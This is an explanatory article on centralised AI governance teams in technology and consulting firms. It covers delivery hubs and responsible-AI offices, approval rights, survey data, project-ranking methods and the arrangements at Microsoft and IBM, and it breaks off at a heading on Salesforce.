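# Centralised AI governance teams in technology and consulting firms: what they do and how they are criticised

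## What a central AI team is

A central AI team is a unit within a company that has authority over artificial intelligence (AI) projects in several of the company's business units. Payment networks, drug makers and telecoms companies have such teams. So do large technology and consulting firms, some of which also sell advice on setting them up.

The team's work starts with a use case, a specific task that somebody in the firm wants to use AI for, such as searching contracts or screening job applications. At intake, the proposer registers the use case with the team, which sorts it by expected value, risk or both. For a riskier proposal, staff write an impact assessment, which sets out whom the system could affect, what could go wrong and what the firm will do about it. Somebody then approves, changes or rejects the project. A firm's decision rights are its rules on who may make that decision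 and who may halt a system already in use.

*Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how companies choose AI projects, reports that several technology and consulting firms have started using "centralized AI governance teams". In these teams, AI practitioners and experts in the relevant business decide which AI ideas the company should pursue. The paper describes the teams as a one-stop shop: they find and assess use cases, staff the projects, adopt responsible-AI practices (methods for keeping systems fair, safe and open to scrutiny), ensure compliance with regulation, and support development and deployment.

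The paper defines a central AI team in one paragraph of its discussion section. The definition is based on the firms' own web pages, because the study was about something else. The only team the paragraph names is PwC's "AI factory", and PwC also sponsors a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helped fund the research.

### The four examples

Jung and colleagues cite PwC's AI factory, IBM Garage, KPMG Ignition and the Deloitte AI Institute. The firms' own descriptions fit the definition unevenly.

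In *Why you need an AI factory*, PwC advises clients' technology chiefs to organise generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) around small mixed teams, and says it also works this way internally. PwC Belgium's *AI Factory* is a "central delivery hub" that pools technical staff from across the Belgian firm.

IBM Garage is a way of running consulting projects for clients. IBM sends a team of specialists to identify the client's opportunity, quickly builds and tests a first version of a product, and then spreads the product and the working habits through the client's organisation. The service includes what IBM calls a "program governance platform", software that shows the client how much value each project is delivering, down to single features, along with blockages and progress against the business case. Governance here means keeping a programme on budget and on target, and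 IBM's description includes no review of ethics or law.

KPMG Ignition, in Canada, is also a client service. Its designers, programmers and data scientists help clients define a problem and build a product, and clients can book sessions in its "innovation spaces". AI is one of its services, along with digital twins, which are working computer models of physical things. Deloitte launched the Deloitte AI Institute in June 2020 as a centre for AI research and applied innovation, according to AIwire's *Deloitte AI Institute Established to Advance Applied AI Innovation and Research* (2020). Deloitte now uses it to publish an annual survey of AI in business, a catalogue of more than 135 use cases, podcasts and commentary, none of which involves approving projects.

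Two of the four serve clients, one publishes research, and only PwC's has a stated role inside the firm. The definition still fits real internal units, which do much of the listed work under other names. IBM's is the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, which grew out of its privacy office. IBM describes it in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, a survey with case studies published by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals, and Credo AI, which sells governance software. The companies supplied the case studies themselves, so the studies are good evidence of how the firms have organised this work but weak evidence of how well the arrangements work.

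### Delivery hubs and responsible-AI offices

The duties that Jung and colleagues list belong to two quite different jobs, and many firms give them to different people.

A delivery hub chooses, staffs and builds AI projects. It succeeds if the business gets something useful for its money. Firms call this kind of team an AI factory, a studio or a centre of excellence. Deloitte's *Leveling up the AI center of excellence* advises companies to keep a backlog of use cases, treat it like a portfolio of investments, and have the central team work through it methodically.

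A responsible-AI office sets rules and reviews projects for risk, ethics and legal compliance. According to IAPP, Boston Consulting Group's office relies on a software tool that catalogues every internal and client project. Before a project starts, consultants get an initial view of its risks and the safeguards it will need. If the project goes ahead, specialists in engineering, information security, data protection and law contribute to a full impact assessment, each recording the risks they see and the measures they require. A chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the process and review all high-risk cases. These include everything the law classes as high-risk, plus cases the firm has added, such as systems that may involve children.

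Such an office can be as small as one person. Microsoft's training page *Design a system for AI governance* compares three options. A single chief ethics officer can decide quickly but may struggle to get measures carried out across the company. An ethics office has dedicated staff at many levels. A committee consists of senior leaders and outside experts who mostly have other jobs. Microsoft recommends a combination.

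Sometimes one unit both governs AI and helps build it. At TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, the Data & Trust Office wrote the policies and training for generative AI and worked with the technology department to build the platform through which employees reach approved AI tools. It also receives the business units' impact assessments. Combining the jobs reduces handovers and raises risk questions with the builders early, but people may be reviewing work in which they have a stake. In *Designing AI Governance Structures*, written for the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, Spink and Davis (2025) see a possible conflict of interest wherever one team both implements and oversees AI. They advise that delivery teams should never be the only approvers of their own systems.

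### Who may approve or stop a project

Suppose the personnel department of a large firm wants software that ranks job applicants.

In a centralised structure, the personnel department submits its software proposal to one company-wide body, and only that body may approve it. The body can also order the software switched off later if its charter includes that power.

In a federated model, the head of the personnel department approves the software within minimum rules that bind the whole company. The head is also responsible for the results and for stopping the software if necessary. Central staff may write the rules and offer advice, but they cannot veto a project that follows the rules.

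Hub-and-spoke structures divide the decision by risk. A named person in the personnel department registers the software and completes a standard review. The department could approve a tool for booking interview rooms on the spot, but this software ranks applicants, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Under most firms' rules, the proposal would therefore go to the central team, which alone could approve it. Spink and Davis, who treat hub-and-spoke as the common form of a "hybrid" approach, stress that the triggers for sending a case to the central team must be explicit and checkable. They suggest potential for serious customer harm, the use of sensitive data and the automation of significant decisions. It matters who applies these triggers, because if a department wrongly rates its own project as low-risk, the central team may never review it.

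These distinctions are less clear in practice. IBM is close to a textbook hub-and-spoke, with a core team in its privacy and technology office and compliance specialists in the business units. Mastercard's core team screens AI initiatives from every department and passes anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders. IAPP describes the team and council as advising departments on how to reduce risk. AstraZeneca has a board that approves high-risk use cases and a separate consultancy service that only gives guidance, according to Spink and Davis. Mastercard and AstraZeneca both have a central AI body, but only AstraZeneca's has an explicit power to refuse.

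### Chief AI officers, team size and reporting lines

A chief AI officer is a senior executive responsible for a company's AI strategy and often for its risks as well. Estimates of how many companies have one vary widely. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The 2026 CEO study* (2026) puts the share at 76%, up from 26% a year earlier. That survey covered 2,000 chief executives worldwide, according to AAP's press release *IBM Study*. JD Supra's *The State of AI*, reporting on another 2026 survey of company leaders, gives 38.5%, up from 33.1%, even counting people with an equivalent role under another title. Both surveys show the role spreading, but at very different rates, and their samples differ too much to establish how common it is.

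A chief AI officer is also not always the main decision-maker on AI. The Futurum Group (2026) surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI in large companies. A chief AI officer was the main decision-maker in 29.4% of the organisations that the firm rated most mature and in 11.5% of the rest, which works out at roughly 14% overall.

Counts of central bodies vary just as much, partly because the surveys ask about different things.

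| Body | Share of organisations | Respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI board | 55% | 1,808 worldwide, 2024 | Gartner, cited by Spink and Davis |
| Committee that deals with AI, alone or among other topics | 39% | More than 670 in 45 countries and territories, spring 2024 | IAPP |
| AI risk or governance committee | 33% | 418 in Australia, 2025 | Responsible AI Index, cited by Spink and Davis |

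Delivery hubs look more common than committees. In an August 2025 survey of 894 respondents, 58% said that an AI centre of excellence coordinated their AI work, and 13% said that nobody did. The figures come from *The Chief AI Officer* (Dayaratna, 2026), written for the research firm IDC and sponsored by Microsoft, which sells software for managing AI agents. The 58% includes both centres that follow a ranking of projects set by top executives and centres that have no deliberate ranking, so some of these hubs coordinate projects without choosing among them.

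Most teams that do AI governance work are small. When IAPP asked how many people organisations would need for this work over the following year, 78% gave a number between one and ten, and the average was 9.8. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no more people, and 64% called their budget insufficient. Very few organisations had a stand-alone AI governance department. Primary responsibility most often sat with privacy teams (22%), legal and compliance teams (22%) or IT (17%). The most senior AI governance employee reported to the general counsel in 23% of organisations, the chief executive in 17% and the chief information officer in 14%.

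Those answers date from spring 2024 and come from a body with deep roots in the privacy profession, which may explain why privacy ranks so high. A newer survey of nearly 500 respondents by McKinsey and Stanford University found instead that technology, information security and compliance functions mainly run AI governance, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter. IAPP's *A view from DC*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that companies have moved ownership away from data and analytics departments towards dedicated AI-governance roles. Both findings can be true if firms are creating the new posts inside technology, security and compliance departments.

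### From analytics centres to late 2026

Central AI teams have two origins. The delivery hub comes from the analytics centre of excellence, a shared pool of data specialists that many large companies set up in the 2010s because no single department had enough work to keep them busy. Deloitte still treats whether to centralise "analytics and AI" as one question.

Responsible-AI offices mostly grew out of privacy and legal work, starting in about 2018, when the European Union's data protection law took effect. The legal and data protection department at Randstad, a recruitment company, identified the legal implications of machine learning in 2018, and the firm adopted AI principles in 2019. Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams had worked together on the EU law, and the company merged their efforts into one AI governance programme in 2022. IBM's office has similar origins.

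Generative AI expanded the scale of the work from 2023. One purchased model could now serve dozens of departments, which gave firms a reason to build shared hubs. PwC put $1 billion over three years into its own rollout and those of its clients. In October 2024, a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission of 624 AI use cases at 23 financial firms found that the most mature firms had taken a centralised approach, while less mature firms generally had not. The regulator treated having an AI committee as one sign of maturity, so the finding reflects its preferences more than it shows what works. The first key obligations of the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025.

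By late 2026, written responsible-AI policies were widespread. The share of businesses without one fell from 24% to 11% during 2025, according to AI Index figures reported by IAPP. However, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing more slowly than the use of AI.

People disagree about who should make decisions about AI projects. A central team can compare projects from across the company and hold them to one standard, but the people who build and use a system know its data, its users and its likely faults. Jung and colleagues themselves worry that managers with little knowledge of AI choose the projects. People also disagree about whether having a central team reduces the number of failed projects, people harmed and breaches of the law.

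## The case for one team that chooses and staffs AI projects

Supporters of delivery hubs point to problems in companies without one. PwC's *2026 AI business predictions* describes a common mistake it calls "crowdsourcing", in which staff across the company start AI projects and senior managers then try to make a strategy out of them. PwC argues that these projects may not match the company's priorities, that staff rarely execute them with precision, and that they almost never transform the business. Many employees may end up using AI while the company's results barely change. PwC wants top management to pick a few workflows where AI could bring large gains, assign its best people to them and, in many cases, run the programme through a central hub.

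Writing for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Martin, Ebeling and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Why Your Organization Needs an AI Hub*. They describe companies where business units launch pilots that seldom spread, technology departments install tools without anyone planning how jobs will change, and legal and security staff write rules that project teams do not build into their work. They argue that a hub prevents duplicated work, concentrates scarce specialists and lets the company reuse what it builds.

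Microsoft's internal IT organisation set up an AI centre of excellence in 2023, mainly to give advice and encourage experiments. Microsoft (2026) reports that, as more teams built tools, several of them solved similar problems separately and interpreted the company's standards differently. The teams also built many AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Administrators trying to count the agents had to look in several places and found a different number in each. Microsoft then gave the centre a larger role in setting priorities and coordinating the work.

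One argument for a single team is that specialists are scarce, which is also why firms set up analytics centres in the 2010s. PwC reckons that technical specialists in a hub can usually work on many projects at once.

Reuse matters more now that one generative model can serve many departments. Older AI systems usually needed a new model for each task, so a model that predicted machine failures was of no use to the legal department. PwC's *Guide to scaling generative AI for your business* therefore advises companies to look for "patterns", or uses that recur across departments. Its example is extracting information from documents, which may bring a modest gain in one department but a very large one if every department does it.

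PwC and BCG both sell help with building hubs, and PwC also sells software for running AI agents. Microsoft describes its own disorder and then recommends Agent 365, its product for counting and monitoring agents. The consulting firms chose their own examples, all of them unnamed clients and none with a hub that failed. Readers can, however, check the argument about reuse with arithmetic.

### When a repeatable tool beats a bigger one-off

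PwC claims that a moderately valuable use case that other departments can repeat will often bring a better return than a high-value use case limited to one department. The numbers below are invented to test this.

Suppose a tool is worth $200,000 to each business unit that uses it. The first version costs $300,000 to build, and adapting it for each additional unit costs $50,000. The company could instead build a one-off system for a single unit, with a net gain of $400,000.

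In one unit, the repeatable tool loses $100,000. Each further unit then adds $150,000, which is the $200,000 of value minus the $50,000 of adaptation. For *n* units, the net gain in dollars is:

150,000 × *n* − 250,000

With four units, the repeatable tool gives $350,000, which is still less than the one-off. With five it gives $500,000 and with six $650,000, so it gives more than the one-off from the fifth unit on.

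A business unit deciding alone would turn down a $300,000 tool that is worth $200,000 to it. If two such units share the tool, it is worth $400,000, more than it costs, but only somebody who knows about both units can see that. This is the best argument for reviewing proposals from the whole company together.

The result depends heavily on the cost of reuse, which is higher if the second unit stores its documents in a different system, works in another language or needs different security controls. The next table shows the net gain at three levels of this cost, with everything else unchanged.

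| Units using the tool | $50,000 per further unit | $100,000 per further unit | $150,000 per further unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| 4 | $350,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 | $650,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| 7 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 | $1,550,000 | $1,000,000 | $450,000 |

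If adaptation costs $100,000, the tool matches the one-off at six units and beats it from the seventh. At $150,000, it needs twelve units, which is more than many companies have. At $200,000, each new unit costs as much as it gains, so the company never recovers its initial loss.

Running costs can have a similar effect. In *Architects of intent*, an article for PwC, Dasaur and Likens warn that charges for using AI models can rise faster than expected, so that a system that looked cheap in a pilot becomes expensive at scale. If the invented tool costs $50,000 to run in each unit, and the adaptation cost returns to $50,000, the net gain at six units falls from $650,000 to $350,000, and the one-off again has the larger net gain until the tool reaches a seventh unit.

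The value may also fall as the tool spreads, since the units with the most to gain will probably adopt it first. If the tool is worth $200,000 in the first three units but only $100,000 in the next three, six units again bring $350,000.

Staffing the hub with four coordinators at $160,000 a year each would use up nearly all of the $650,000 from the best case, so a hub needs a steady supply of such tools to pay for itself. PwC's claim is therefore plausible for tools that are cheap to adapt and that many units want, but it supports central selection only where units would otherwise fail to find and share each other's work.

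### From proposal to working tool

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department wants a tool that finds renewal dates and penalty clauses in supplier contracts. Together, the accounts by Microsoft, PwC and BCG describe most of how a hub would handle the request.

At Microsoft, any employee can propose an idea by filling in a form, and the centre's strategy team decides which ideas have priority. PwC criticises companies that let projects started by staff pile up, but it also wants managers to spot useful inventions by staff and turn them into properly supported systems.

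The hub then checks the idea's value. Microsoft asks what the problem is, why it matters, who the customer is, how things stand now, and how the team will show that the tool caused any improvement. The purchasing department might record how many hours its buyers spend searching contracts and how many renewal dates they missed last year. Without those figures, nobody could tell a year later whether the tool had helped.

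The next step is to check whether the project is feasible. PwC tells companies to identify gaps in data, technology and skills, and to work out how much time and money it would take to close them. For example, half the contracts may be poor scans, or the department may keep them in a system that the AI model cannot access. The hub then ranks the proposal against the others and gives it a team if it ranks high enough.

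PwC calls this team a pod. Each pod serves one business area and has six roles:

- The pod leader decides what the project is for and keeps track of its value.
- The business analyst knows the work that the tool will change, turns the department's wishes into detailed requirements and sets weekly targets.
- The data engineer finds the contracts and puts them into a form that the model can use.
- The prompt engineer writes and adjusts the instructions that the model receives, so that it returns the right clause.
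- The model mechanic customises the model itself and takes charge of the technical side once the tool is in use.
- The data scientist advises the prompt engineer and model mechanic on accuracy, and splits the code into parts that other projects can use.

One person can fill the same role in several pods. Model mechanics and data scientists move between pods most easily, while the business analyst needs experience of the pod's particular work. Pods also share senior oversight, user-experience designers and toolkits of ready-made code and prompts. A seventh pod should therefore need fewer new people than the first.

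PwC says 90 days are often enough to get the first use cases running and ready to expand. The pod can work this quickly because it adapts an existing model, usually a private version that keeps the company's data inside its own network. PwC also allows up to 60 days to check and strengthen security before a company chooses its projects, so a company starting from nothing may need longer than 90 days. Microsoft's centre reviews the design early in development, partly because teams tend to choose the most flexible software without understanding the security work it requires. BCG's hubs also involve risk and legal specialists from the start.

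A first version also needs more work before it is dependable. Jacob Wilson, who leads PwC's AI factory, says in CTO Magazine's *Building Enterprise-Grade AI* that an agent is ready for a pilot when it can do its task under controlled conditions. For everyday use, it also has to cope with changing conditions, connect securely to the company's other systems and work under clear human oversight. The contract tool might do well on 200 tidy documents and still miss penalty clauses in handwritten amendments.

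If the tool works, the hub looks for other departments that could use it. Sales could adapt the same code and prompts for customer contracts, and property management could adapt them for leases.

The hub keeps monitoring the tool after launch. PwC recommends comparing its output with historical data and having data scientists and experts in the work audit it periodically. Wilson would judge an agent by whether the whole workflow finishes sooner, produces fewer exceptions and costs no more than before. If a tool saves buyers an hour but gives lawyers an hour of corrections, the company gains nothing, though it would see an improvement if it measured only the buyers' time.

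### Two ways to rank projects

A hub with a hundred proposals and enough staff for ten needs a way to rank them. Jung and colleagues interviewed AI professionals about their current practice, and the few who helped choose projects mentioned two methods, the impact-effort matrix and RICE.

An impact-effort matrix sorts projects into four boxes by how much good they would do and how much work they would take. Microsoft's *The AI Revolution* (2023) describes a version that the company's AI centre used. The centre judged business value by possible savings, market opportunity and the effect on users, and effort by missing data, technical complexity and the resources required. It put high-value, low-effort projects first and low-value, high-effort projects last. High-value, high-effort projects still deserved attention, but the centre had to decide when to start them.

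By 2026 Microsoft had changed what it meant by "implementation effort", which is still one of its two measures. It now describes effort as defining the problem, the customer and the starting figures. Defining these makes the benefits easier to check later, but the measure no longer covers how hard the project will be.

RICE puts a number on each project. The software company Intercom devised it to decide which product improvements to make first, and Intercom's *RICE* (2018) explains the four parts:

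- Reach is the number of people or events that the project will affect in a set period, such as customers per quarter.
- Impact is the size of the effect on each person. A massive effect counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1, a low one as 0.5 and a minimal one as 0.25.
- Confidence is how well the evidence supports the estimates: 100% for high, 80% for medium and 50% for low.
- Effort is the total working time in person-months, where one person-month is what one team member can do in a month.

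The score is reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort. Intercom's three sample projects come out like this:

| Project | Reach per quarter | Impact | Confidence | Effort (person-months) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 3 | 100% | 2 | 675 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 80% | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 800 |

Project 3 ranks first because it should take only one month of work, even though its estimates have the weakest support. If it took two months, its score would fall to 400, tying it with Project 2 for last place. Effort is hard to predict for AI projects because a team may not know how well a model will perform until they try it. *A better way to prioritize feature backlogs*, from the software company Grafana Labs, adds that reach is hard to define for entirely new products and that confidence is "notoriously difficult to estimate".

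RICE leaves out several things that matter to a hub. Effort includes the labour of building a system but not the charges for running it. The score also excludes the value of parts that later projects could reuse, unless somebody includes those projects in the estimate of reach. Intercom accepts that teams may have to do a low-scoring project first because another depends on it, and treats the score as a guide that they can knowingly depart from.

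The scale also has no value for harm. Its lowest impact is 0.25, so even a project that injures some of the people it reaches gets a positive score. A tool for screening job applicants could score well by saving recruiters time, and the calculation would not count the people it wrongly rejected.

The matrix has a similar gap. Jung and colleagues point out that effort doesn't fully capture ethical risk, and that using the matrix generally means assuming the system can be built. Their replacement plots benefit against risk. Before placing a project on it, each team member answers 15 questions about whether people would want the system and whether the company can build and afford it. The questions also cover biased data, the consequences of errors, misuse and harm to society.

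The researchers tried this with 15 professionals in four teams, who assessed six ideas for AI in education. All four teams rated two ideas high in risk and low in benefit: a system for grading teachers' performance and a system that watches pupils for signs of cheating in exams. Participants agreed quickly on risks but took longer on benefits, because those who pay for a system, those who use it and those it affects are often different people. They also noticed that the questions omitted legal restrictions, which they considered just as important.

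The trial suggests that a team can consider harm early without slowing down much, since each workshop took 90 minutes. It provides no evidence that the method picks better projects. Nobody built the systems, no comparison group used the older matrix, and the participants were strangers judging ideas outside their own fields.

A careful ranking may also have little effect on what the company builds. The participants who helped choose projects said that board members and investors often overrode the ranking in favour of ambitious, risky ideas that were fashionable in the market. In a BCG analysis that Martin and colleagues cite, 73% of chief executives said they had the final say on AI decisions, about twice the share of a year earlier. PwC wants senior leaders to choose, but the benefits it expects depend on their choosing by value and feasibility, and a hub cannot make them do so.

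### From pods to agents

PwC designed its six-role pod in 2023–24, when most business uses of generative AI involved a person asking a model for text, code or an answer. Its 2026 advice focuses on agents that carry out whole stretches of work, and it calls the hub an "AI studio". The studio has reusable technical parts, a method for assessing use cases, an isolated test environment, procedures for deploying systems, and skilled staff. The factory already had most of these. Wilson still had the title of AI Factory Leader when he discussed the 2026 predictions.

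Staffing has changed more. PwC now expects demand for generalists who understand a wide range of tasks well enough to supervise agents. According to PwC's *No more pyramids*, one experienced software engineer can direct agents through design, testing and documentation, which used to need a team. *Our six business predictions for AI in 2026* (2026), from PwC Ghana, lists agent engineers and escalation specialists as new IT roles. Escalation specialists presumably take over cases that an agent cannot or should not handle.

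Some coordination has moved into software. PwC's *From backlog to breakthrough* describes "manager" agents that divide a job among specialised agents and combine the results. People watch and control the agents through an orchestration layer, a program that brings a company's agents into one view. PwC also wants agents to check each other's work. For riskier tasks, it wants the checking agent to use a model from a different supplier, presumably so that both agents are less likely to make the same mistake. PwC sells an orchestration program, agent OS, and PwC's *The AI agent platform for enterprises* advertises the program's reusable connections to company tools and data.

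These changes weaken one argument for a hub and strengthen another. If one engineer with agents can do the work of several specialists, departments have less need to borrow people from a central pool. But if every department can easily create agents, the company will have more of them to count, test and connect, as Microsoft found.

PwC has also changed its advice on what to build. It previously wanted the factory to look for a pattern of moderate value that the company could repeat widely. In its 2026 predictions, it tells companies to "go narrow and deep" by choosing a valuable workflow and redesigning all of it, perhaps down to a single step. Dasaur and Likens likewise want companies to manage a collection of redesigned workflows instead of use cases.

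A redesigned workflow should be worth more than a search tool, but it will be harder to copy. The contract tool could move from purchasing to sales with small changes, while a new purchasing process, with new jobs and approval rules, might be useless to sales. In the invented calculation, both the value per unit and the cost of each further unit would rise. PwC's answer is a shared library of agents, templates and tools, which lets departments reuse parts of a process even when they cannot reuse the whole. The savings depend on how much of the cost is software, and PwC attributes only about 20% of a project's value to technology and the rest to redesigning work.

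### BCG's hub and its four phases

BCG gives its hub four functions. Coherence means having one direction for the company's AI projects and shared standards for data and tools. Speed comes from putting engineers, data scientists, product managers and business experts in one team whose methods improve with use. Governance means building risk, legal and security work and the measurement of value into each project from the start. Adoption means getting employees and managers to change how they work, which BCG considers the largest part of the job. In its experience, 70% of the value of AI comes from changes to working methods and organisation, 20% from data and 10% from algorithms. BCG and PwC agree that redesigning work matters more than technology, but neither explains how it measured the shares, and both sell this kind of redesign.

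A hub can have from ten full-time employees to more than a hundred. It may report to the head of technology, strategy, finance or personnel, or directly to the chief executive, depending on what the company wants from AI. BCG insists that the chief executive make that decision and that the hub needs explicit authority over all the company's AI work.

It does not expect the hub to run every project for ever. Ownership moves to the business units as they gain experience:

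| Phase | Who owns the projects | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hub-led | The hub delivers them; business units identify priorities and supply knowledge of the work | Provides nearly all the AI specialists |
| 2. Center and pod | Business units begin to lead more of them | Shares specialists with the units, sets standards and gives expert support |
| 3. Business unit-led | Business units own and deliver them | Monitors and governs the work and improves the shared systems |
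| 4. AI-first | The line between hub and units blurs as agents work across departments | Helps to run and govern a workforce of people and agents |

A medical technology company in the first phase started its hub with about 15 full-time staff. According to Martin and colleagues, this halved the time it took to bring a new use case into operation, though they do not say how long that took before. For the second phase, they describe a consumer goods company that began with marketing, where it built reusable parts before expanding to other departments. A company-wide council set the direction, a central group in the IT department delivered the projects, and small teams worked between IT and the business.

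A large technology company moving towards the third phase has about 100 full-time people in its AI organisation. Most of its resources are in the business units, so its central team may be smaller than that. The fourth phase is a long-term goal for most companies, and BCG gives no example of one that has reached it.

Before business units take over in the third phase, they need enough AI specialists of their own, a shared data platform, reliable measurements, and leaders who support the work and can develop the specialists they inherit. Security and risk controls must already be part of the systems they use. BCG sets no thresholds for any of these, so the hub's leaders can argue that the units are not ready. It does warn that handing over projects too late will create a bottleneck, and that spreading ownership widely from the start will fragment the company's efforts. Companies with more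 experience can start close to the second phase.

In BCG's plan, the business units identify priorities even in the first phase, and by the third they have taken over delivery and most of the specialists. The hub keeps the standards, monitoring and shared systems, and its work becomes much more like that of a responsible-AI office. PwC's 2026 programme has no comparable timetable for handing over control. Top management chooses the priority areas, and the rest of the company follows once those have succeeded.

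## The case for one team that reviews risk and handles compliance

A responsible-AI office can delay or refuse a project and builds nothing the company can sell, so its supporters need different arguments from those for a delivery hub. They say that somebody must be accountable for the company's AI, that the same rules should apply to every product, and that regulators will expect records.

Many companies have not decided who is responsible for their AI. In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, an Australian survey that Spink and Davis cite, 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of designing and building responsible AI, but only 25% had clearly assigned the roles. Without such roles, a complaint about a biased system can pass from the engineers to the supplier to the lawyers, each of whom thinks someone else is in charge. Spink and Davis want one senior executive, such as the chief risk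 officer, to be accountable for AI governance.

The argument for common rules is clearest for a company with several similar products. If a bank has one chatbot for mortgages and another for savings, and each product team writes its own rules, one bot may recommend investments while the other refuses. A central office can write one rule for both. Salesforce, a business software company, has a rule of this kind for its customers. According to its *Trust in the Era of Agents*, they may not use its AI services to give people individual medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviews and approves it.

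An article for IAPP (2023) describes how Collibra, which sells data-management software, collects records on AI systems. A manager who wants a system fills in questionnaires about its data, algorithm, purpose, expected return, human oversight and security. This takes the manager more time at the start, but the reviewers then have what they need in one place. When there is a new law, the company can search its records instead of asking every department what it runs. A central team can also read the law for the whole company. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its internal rules for AI, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

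These arguments support a central office that writes rules, keeps a register and deals with regulators. They do not show that the office should also approve projects, since business units could follow the common rules and make their own decisions. To justify central approval, supporters need to show that units misjudge their own systems. Spink and Davis think optimism makes this likely, though they want central approval only for high-risk cases.

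### What an expert panel said

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 12 experts from companies, universities and other organisations whether one function should manage responsible AI, rather than many functions and business units. Half agreed or strongly agreed. The Review's article *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports that 11 of the 12 wrote that management should be both centralised and decentralised. The caption to the article's chart says only that 92% of the panel mentioned centralised management.

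The written answers differ less than the votes. David Hardoon, who works for a data company and a bank in the Philippines, strongly agreed with the statement but wants each function to put the rules into practice itself. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF wants a central function that is ultimately accountable and relies on good practice throughout the organisation. Paula Goldman, who heads Salesforce's ethics office, neither agreed nor disagreed. She thinks engineering, security, product and legal staff need to handle different parts of the work, with an oversight function that can see all of it.

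Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed. She accepts that central management puts every project through the same checks, but thinks this becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex. She also wants everyone in the development chain to take part according to their expertise.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the word "management", which can mean writing the rules or applying them. Sonna, however, objects to central review itself. The panel is too small to show how common any of these views is, and some of its members run responsible-AI programmes themselves.

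MIT Sloan Management Review recommends a central team but warns that, without clear decision rights, it will have responsibility but no authority. A team that covers every use of AI in the company may also become a bottleneck, while one that covers only recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere, including shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that the company has not approved or does not know about.

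### Microsoft

Microsoft has a hub-and-spoke structure. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the company-wide rules, prepares staff to follow them and reviews sensitive cases. The senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters, according to Microsoft training material. In the product groups, employees known as Responsible AI Champs advise colleagues and refer difficult cases upwards alongside their full-time jobs. Microsoft wants the Champs to inform decision-makers, not police them.

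The training material also describes the Aether Committee, whose six working groups advise senior leaders and the office. Its findings help Microsoft decide which sensitive uses to decline or limit. The newer account of the governance structure, in the September 2026 report, describes a Responsible AI Council of senior managers from every part of the business and does not mention Aether. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council's quarterly meetings.

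Review begins with a short set of factual questions. A product team answers them, and software sends the team the requirements for its level of risk. A project becomes a "sensitive use" if somebody could foresee its use or misuse having one of these effects:

- It could affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
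- It could restrict people's human rights, as cameras with AI might if they discouraged people from assembling in public.

Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of all the cases the programme has handled since 2019. Over 30% of them involved agents or similar systems. In the same period, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

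The risk rating also affects who tests a system. Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack systems to find their faults, works independently of the product teams and tests systems the company rates as high-risk. Product teams generally do this testing themselves on other systems, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure published by the OECD.

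Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a sensitive-use review. The reviewers were concerned about inaccurate work, harmful content and attacks that hide instructions for the agent in a document or web page. The finished product needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave that approval in the original instructions. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. The company's account does not separate the safeguards that reviewers demanded from those the product team would have added anyway.

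Senior leaders at Microsoft can stop a release. The Office of Responsible AI can also stop some projects because it defines a list of restricted uses, and Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a use on that list. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. It is less clear whether the office can block an ordinary sensitive use when the product group objects. Microsoft publishes the number of reviews but not the number of refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often anyone uses these powers.

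### IBM

IBM set up its central body in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board and later renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. Its members come from many parts of the company, including research, policy and product management. A Policy Advisory Committee of very senior leaders oversees the board and helps decide how much risk IBM will accept.

Each IBM business unit has "focal points", staff trained in AI ethics who examine proposed uses first. They consider what data the system draws on, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it to cause harm. IBM (2024) says they reduce the risks of individual cases and forward projects to the board when necessary. The focal points' judgement therefore largely determines which projects the board sees. A network of volunteers promotes the company's principles among colleagues, and a project office prepares the board's agendas and connects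 the groups (IBM, 2023).

IBM's system grew out of its privacy work, so staff could handle new AI rules with existing processes and software. In a statement on IBM's responsible technology page, the board's co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster.

IBM's descriptions of the board's power differ. The 2024 document gives it a mission of "governance and decision-making", which suggests it can refuse a project. Security Intelligence, an IBM publication, describes a team that "defines, maintains and advises" on ethics policies and practices. Christina Shim, a board member, spoke of the "recommendations that we put forward" in an interview with Technology Magazine (2025). None of these accounts names a person or body that can block a release a business unit wants. A dispute would presumably go to the Policy Advisory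 Committee, because it oversees the board.

### Salesforce

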